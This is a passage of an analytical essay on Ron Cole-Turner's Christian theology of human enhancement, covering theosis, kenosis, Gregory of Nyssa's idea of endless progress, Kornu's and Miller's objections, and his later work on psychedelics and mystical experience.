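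The parallel between enhancement and glorification is limited, because a drug that makes someone taller than average raises one trait, whereas glorification is supposed to transform the whole person and to be God's work. The parallel also doesn't show that any particular enhancement is good. But it is a problem for Christians who accept every therapy and reject every enhancement on the ground that people should never go beyond restoration, because they expect God to take people beyond it.

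Cole-Turner begins the chapter by putting enhancement at the centre of Christianity. At the end, he calls the Christian version of transhumanism "more profound" because it renounces self-enhancement to serve God's purposes for the cosmos. These claims are compatible because he distinguishes between change that people receive while serving a larger purpose and change they pursue for their own benefit.

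That distinction works against transhumanists who mainly want more life and power for themselves, but not against all transhumanists. Cole-Turner's open essay *Would You Take A "Jesus Pill"?*, which readers were discussing by November 2016, describes the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson as transhumanists who want to make people more compassionate before modern weapons and climate change destroy them. That aim is hardly selfish. To show that Christian transhumanism is more profound than theirs, Cole-Turner would have to argue for its account of God as well as for generosity.

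### Kenosis and indifference

In 2018 Cole-Turner made renouncing self-enhancement the centre of his argument. In *"Theosis" and Human Enhancement*, Cole-Turner (2018) writes that theosis means becoming like God in self-giving love, and so it calls people to empty the self instead of expanding it. He worries that enhancement technologies draw on the desire for a larger self, and that Christians who live among them may therefore misunderstand theosis as becoming more powerful.

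The Greek word for this emptying is kenosis. It comes from the second chapter of Paul's Letter to the Philippians, where Christ has the form of God but empties himself, takes the form of a servant and accepts death on a cross. In *The Pilgrim's Progress or Regress?*, the physician and theologian Kimbell Kornu (2024) reconciles this descent with the ascent of theosis. According to Kornu, Paul thinks the cross reveals God's permanent character. If God is self-giving, a person who becomes more like God also becomes more self-giving.

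Cole-Turner concludes from this that enhancement is "largely a matter of indifference" if theosis defines the Christian life. A stronger body or a longer life does not make anyone more loving, and a weak person with a short life can love just as well.

The conclusion is persuasive for such traits, but the accompanying suspicion is less so. In the "Jesus pill" essay, Cole-Turner asks whether expanding the self is not the very definition of "egotistical self-aggrandizement". This confuses a person's abilities with her self-importance. A surgeon who acquires steadier hands becomes more capable, but she may be no vainer. The advice to empty oneself is also good for a tyrant, but someone whose family already takes all her time and money may need to keep more for herself.

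### Whether the papers fit together

Kornu notices that Cole-Turner both sets selfishness against kenosis and welcomes technology as a means of transforming creation, but Kornu rejects the attempt to hold the two together. The 2015 article in *Theology and Science* is about technology's contribution to God's work in the world, while the 2018 article is about the use of enhancement by someone trying to become like God. Technology can be important to God's work and still be nearly irrelevant to becoming like God, so indifference to technology is less strange than it first seems, even if God uses it to bring about the future of creation.

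Suppose, in an example that is not Cole-Turner's, that a safe drug doubles a healthy adult's memory. A law student takes it to finish ahead of her classmates. A nurse at a refugee clinic takes it to remember the histories of hundreds of patients who have lost their papers. On the 2018 view, the drug brings neither woman closer to God. The nurse's generosity brings her closer, and she was generous before she took the drug. On the 2015 view, the drug may still contribute to God's work, because fewer patients receive the wrong treatment.

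If the nurse stopped taking the drug, she would be no less generous, but her patients would be worse off. So a technology can be indifferent to a person's spiritual life even when something important depends on it. Calling the drug indifferent also leaves open whether it is fairly priced, or whether the law student is cheating. Those questions need ordinary ethical arguments about fairness, as they did when Cole-Turner rejected the line between therapy and enhancement.

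The word "largely" also leaves room for exceptions. In *Christian Perspectives on Transhumanism and the Church*, Cole-Turner and Steve Donaldson, who directs the computer science programme at Samford University, asked how technology can help or harm "genuine spiritual transformation", which presupposes that it can do at least one. They published the fifteen-chapter collection in August 2018 to help churches think about subjects such as brain implants and immortality. In its description of the book, the publisher asks how technological enhancement differs from the traditional kind, and whether spiritual practices can help Christians use technology without adopting its values.

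Moral enhancement is the hardest case for the claim of indifference. The 2018 article appeared in *Theology and Science* under the heading "Moral enhancement and deification through technology?", but Cole-Turner had already imagined, in his essay, a pill without side effects that would make him 5% less self-absorbed and 5% more empathetic. Such a pill would affect the quality that he identifies with becoming like God. If it worked, someone who wanted theosis could hardly be as indifferent to it as to a pill for height.

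In the essay, Cole-Turner leaves to philosophers the objection that self-giving must be a free act, which a change in brain chemistry cannot replace. He says religious people may not find this objection persuasive, because to become more loving is to become more fully human. He doubts whether anyone would want to take the pill, and suspects that most people would prefer everyone else to take it. Religion was supposed to make people better, he writes, but its record is "not exactly encouraging", so he is "open to other suggestions".

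## Human perfection without a fixed goal, from 2022

Anyone who designs a pill to make people better needs some idea of what a better person is. In *Techne and Teleios*, Cole-Turner (2022) asks whether human enhancement needs an ideal to direct it, and whether Christian theology can supply one when the wider culture does not agree on one. In 2008 he had agreed with James Keenan that the difficulty with perfection is deciding which perfection to pursue. In the 2022 abstract, he writes that theology "rejects the possibility of any defined human goal". In this view, human beings find their goal in relationship to God, and no description of a finished human being can capture it.

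The article appeared in an issue of *Christian Bioethics* on whether transhumanism is compatible with the incarnation. Parks (2022) introduces the issue in *God Became Human So That Humans Could Become Posthuman?* and says that two of its articles concern what limits, if any, human perfection has in light of Christ's.

### Gregory of Nyssa on endless progress

*Techne* is Greek for craft or skill, and *teleios* means "mature" or "perfect". Jesus uses *teleios* in Matthew's Gospel when he tells his disciples to be perfect, as their heavenly Father is perfect. The choice of translation matters because "perfect" can imply that no further improvement is possible, while a mature person can go on learning.

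Cole-Turner draws on three early bishops. In the second century, Irenaeus taught that God made human beings immature and meant them to grow. Athanasius summed up theosis in a saying about God becoming human. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa wrote *The Life of Moses* for a young monk who had asked him how to become perfect. Gregory's idea of an infinite ascent leads most directly to Cole-Turner's conclusion.

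Kimbell Kornu's 2024 article *The Pilgrim's Progress or Regress?* explains Gregory's reasoning. Greek philosophers had distrusted infinity because they thought goodness needed order and boundaries. Gregory said that God's infinity is the source of God's goodness. To be perfect is to be like God, so perfection has no upper limit. Earlier thinkers had also regarded human changeability as a kind of curse that kept people going round in circles. Gregory pointed out that a creature that can change can also improve, so a person can become more like God for ever. Each advance increases the desire for more, and the progress itself is the perfection. Gregory found this idea in Paul's Letter to the Philippians, where Paul describes himself as "straining forward to what lies ahead".

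According to Kornu, Cole-Turner concludes from Gregory that the stages of human transformation are unlimited because God is unlimited, and that nobody can specifically define the human goal or human perfection.

Gregory's ascent has a direction even though it has no final stage, since he describes it as growth in virtue. Similarly, there is no largest whole number, but anyone can say which of two numbers is larger. The argument therefore rules out a blueprint for the finished human being, but Cole-Turner can still say that a generous person is more like God than a cruel one. He needs to be able to say this because he argued in 2018 that becoming like God means self-giving.

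Most decisions about enhancement do not require a blueprint for the ideal human. Parents could welcome a treatment that halved their child's risk of cancer without one. A blueprint matters more to someone who wants to redesign the species, and Cole-Turner's argument gives Christians a reason to distrust that project. If the human goal is a relationship with God, no combination of height, intelligence and lifespan would complete a human being, and a woman with dementia may be no further from the goal than an Olympic athlete. But the argument does not help an engineer choose which of two drugs to develop.

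### Kornu's objection about progress

Kornu notes that endless human improvement "can easily sound like a transhumanist" idea. He summarises Cole-Turner as saying that human enhancement has no goal, then adds, "In this way, technological progress and divine progress are one." That last claim is Kornu's own inference, and he does not quote Cole-Turner saying it. His summary also omits that Cole-Turner's abstract places the human goal in a relationship to God.

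The inference does not fit Cole-Turner's other work. If technological progress and progress towards God were the same, everyone who gained new powers would become more like God, which contradicts his 2018 account of theosis as self-emptying. In his 2011 blog post, *New Book on "Transhumanism and Transcendence"*, he had already asked whether overcoming biology through technology is "the truest and highest form of human transcendence". The best support for Kornu is Cole-Turner's 2015 claim that God works through technology, but that claim is compatible with the 2018 account, as the example of the nurse's memory drug showed.

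Kornu's larger objection, which does not depend on that inference, concerns what people are progressing towards. He borrows an example from Dotan Leshem, who argues in *The Origins of Neoliberalism* that Gregory's idea of endless desire and growth became a foundation for the modern pursuit of endless economic growth. The same pattern can therefore serve very different desires. Kornu thinks that Christians seeking deification desire God and grow in love, while transhumanists desire their own fulfilment and grow in power. Gregory had warned that someone ruled by disordered desires becomes less than human, so Kornu concludes that technology can advance while the people who use it get worse.

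He supports this with a history of science drawn largely from the historian Peter Harrison. Before the seventeenth century, *scientia* meant a habit of clear thinking that students acquired by, for example, working through proofs in geometry. Later "science" came to mean a method and a body of knowledge. Francis Bacon wanted this knowledge to give people power over nature and relieve human suffering, and he left mastery of one's own passions to religion. Kornu then adds Nietzsche's idea that a will to power drives all living things. He thinks transhumanists combine Bacon's aim with Nietzsche's view of nature when they propose to direct human evolution.

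Kornu gives a painful example of technical progress without moral progress. After his sister Lillian had a bone marrow transplant for leukaemia, a biopsy found no cancer cells. Then a liver biopsy seemed to set off complications that left her on a ventilator. The family asked to see the doctor who had performed it, but a nurse told them he would not speak to them because he dealt only with the liver, not the lungs. Lillian died soon afterwards.

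This shows that medicine can become more powerful without doctors becoming kinder, which Cole-Turner would accept, but not that everyone who wants more powerful technology wants it out of self-love. Kornu admits in a note that not all transhumanists take inspiration from Nietzsche. He says this does not affect his argument, but it does, because the argument is partly about what transhumanists desire. He also quotes the Transhumanist Declaration on overcoming "involuntary suffering", and someone could hope to do that mainly for the sake of other people. Kornu and Cole-Turner agree that progress towards God is growth in love, but disagree about whether a person who shares that aim can also be a transhumanist.

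### Kornu's objection about agency

Kornu's second objection is about how people change. The French philosopher Simone Weil distinguished "muscular effort" from attention. A student with a geometry problem has to work at it and then wait for an insight, because she cannot force the solution. Weil thought that even an hour without success prepared the student for prayer. Kornu calls this combination of working and waiting "active receptivity". He contrasts it with the active effort of transhumanists, who in his view rely on willpower and control.

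He develops the idea through Maximus the Confessor, a seventh-century theologian. In the garden of Gethsemane, Christ feared death but submitted his human will to his Father's. Maximus thought this submission allowed other people's wills to align with God's. He also taught that all creatures move towards what they desire and can rest only in God. He compared a deified person to iron in a forge, which remains iron even when fire penetrates it completely. Such a person has reached God by grace and so is at rest, but keeps growing in love because God is infinite. Maximus called this "ever-moving rest". Kornu says that transhumanists, by contrast, strive endlessly without arriving.

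Kornu needs Maximus here because Gregory's pilgrim never reaches a last stage either, so an objection to transhumanism's endlessness would also apply to Gregory. Maximus's idea of rest lets Kornu distinguish more clearly between someone who is already united with God and continues to grow, and someone who will be content only after the next improvement.

But Cole-Turner also credits the transformation to God, so he does not think effort is enough. The remaining disagreement is whether people can use technology while also receiving something they do not control. Ordinary medicine suggests they can, since a surgeon sets a broken bone and then waits, like the patient, for it to heal. Kornu's argument is therefore stronger against people who want complete control than against people who use a particular device.

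Kornu ends with suffering, which he thinks is not good in itself but can help a person grow in love. He imagines Lillian in hospital, holding a pain pump in one hand and a telephone in the other as she gives advice to a friend. The example supports his view that a person can become more loving while she suffers. Lillian is also using technology to relieve her pain, and this does not make her less loving.

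### Miller's objection about personhood and rights

In his 2022 article for the online magazine *Mind Matters*, Joseph Miller argues that human rights have no basis without a fixed definition of human nature. Without one, he says, anyone who appealed to human rights to limit medical experiments would only be appealing to a cultural consensus.

The *Mind Matters* article cites only Cole-Turner's work from 2011 and 2015. His later refusal to define human perfection need not make the problem worse, because deciding who is human is different from deciding what a perfect human would be. A midwife knows that a newborn is human without a theory of the ideal adult. Refusing to define the ideal may even protect people. Miller criticises Teilhard de Chardin for supporting eugenics that would "produce only the best individual types". Such a programme needs a standard for the best type, and Cole-Turner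 says that theology has none to offer.

Miller's most troubling evidence is a sentence from the 2015 *Dialog* article, in which Cole-Turner denies that the human individual or even the human species "has lasting cosmic significance". Miller takes this to mean that humanity is only a means to something better. The sentence is hard to reconcile with the idea that people find their goal in a relationship with God, since a relationship needs someone to take part in it. But the sentence is about the importance of human beings in the history of the universe, and it does not justify sacrificing a patient.

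Other parts of Miller's case depend on doubtful readings. He quotes Cole-Turner's statement that "a humanity that cannot be changed cannot be redeemed", and says that Cole-Turner does not mean a change from sin to perfection. Yet the same passage mentions sin and "the grace of redemption". Miller also says that Cole-Turner's work on human origins denies that people share a common ancestry, and suggests that racists could exploit it. But the passage he quotes contains a reply to racism that is based on introgression, the movement of genes between populations through interbreeding. Interbreeding connects populations, so it is poor support for a racial hierarchy.

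Miller's claim that Cole-Turner hopes for a "disembodied" self has also become harder to defend. Cole-Turner still used the label "Christian transhumanism" in his chapter "Steps toward a theology of Christian transhumanism", in *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics* (Gouw, Green and Peters, 2022). But a *Zygon* article, *Introduction: From San Junipero to Eternity?*, cites him and Micah Redding to support its statement that the Christian Transhumanist Association has "no role for a fleshless future".

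Cole-Turner does not appear to have published a reply to Miller or Kornu. The best answer to Miller is still in his 2008 chapter, where he tied human nature to a relation with God and called for the unconditional inclusion of all human lives. This answer would protect everyone only if the relation does not depend on how a person responds to God. Otherwise babies and atheists might have weaker rights than devout adults. The word "unconditional" suggests that Cole-Turner thinks God establishes the relation, whatever the person believes or can do.

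### Psychedelic drugs and spiritual change

Since retiring, Cole-Turner has mostly written about psychedelic drugs such as LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms". He was already interested in them in 2014, when he published *Entheogens, Mysticism, and Neuroscience*, on the link between these drugs and mystical experience.

In *Psychedelic Mystical Experience* (2022), Cole-Turner responds to a challenge from Huston Smith, a scholar of religion. Smith complained in 1964 that his colleagues were dismissing drug-induced mystical experiences, and he compared those colleagues to the theologians who refused to look through Galileo's telescope. Cole-Turner thinks that if the experiences resemble those of the great mystics, theologians have to interpret them. He also sees a practical need, because doctors may soon give these drugs to millions of patients, some of whom will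 want religious help understanding their experiences.

Cole-Turner cites a 2006 study at Johns Hopkins University in which 22 of 36 volunteers had a "complete" mystical experience after taking psilocybin. A third of the volunteers called it the most spiritually significant experience of their lives. In a pilot study of 15 smokers, 12 quit, and those with higher scores for mystical experience were more likely to succeed. He also reports the risks. In one study, 7 of 18 volunteers felt extreme fear at some point.

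The smoking results are promising, but 15 people are too few to settle much, and the correlation does not show that mystical experience caused anyone to quit. Cole-Turner is also inconsistent, saying at one point that leading researchers are debating whether the treatment requires an intense experience to work, and later that they generally agree it does.

By 2024 Cole-Turner was more cautious. In a paper that year, he criticised the questionnaire behind the Johns Hopkins findings because it includes questions about unity and fusion but never mentions love. Christian mystics, he says, usually describe the loving presence of a God who remains distinct from them, and they care more about a lifelong transformation than about one intense moment. He writes that "selfishness is a thing to be annihilated, but not the self". He adds that people can meet God in love but cannot know God's essence,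 which fits his earlier view that the human goal is a relationship nobody can fully define. The paper appeared three months before Kornu's article and makes love just as central to growth towards God.

Psychedelics come close to being a test of Cole-Turner's views on enhancement, though he does not present them as one. In the 2022 paper he reports that 79% of the Johns Hopkins volunteers felt a moderate or large increase in well-being, and that other studies found lasting gains in altruism. He calls this broader than therapy. If a drug can make a healthy person more altruistic, it resembles the "Jesus pill" he imagined in 2016, and a Christian who wants to become more loving has some reason to be interested in it. His 2024 account suggests that the drug would still not be enough, because it may begin a change, but the person has to interpret the experience and live differently for years afterwards.

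In his 2025 book *Psychedelics and Christian Faith*, Cole-Turner asks whether a psychedelic experience is "an encounter with grace in abundance". He reports that psychedelics tend to move people away from the belief that everything is physical, and that those whose beliefs change most in this way also gain most in mental health. That is weak evidence for the new beliefs, since a comforting belief can help a patient whether or not it is true. Cole-Turner warns against "theological selfies", in which people let their own experience define God, and advises Christians to test what they felt against the tradition and the judgement of their community. He describes a spiritual awakening as growing confidence in being loved and "becoming more loving". A volunteer's family could judge a few years later whether the volunteer had become more loving, even if they could not tell whether the volunteer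 had met God.
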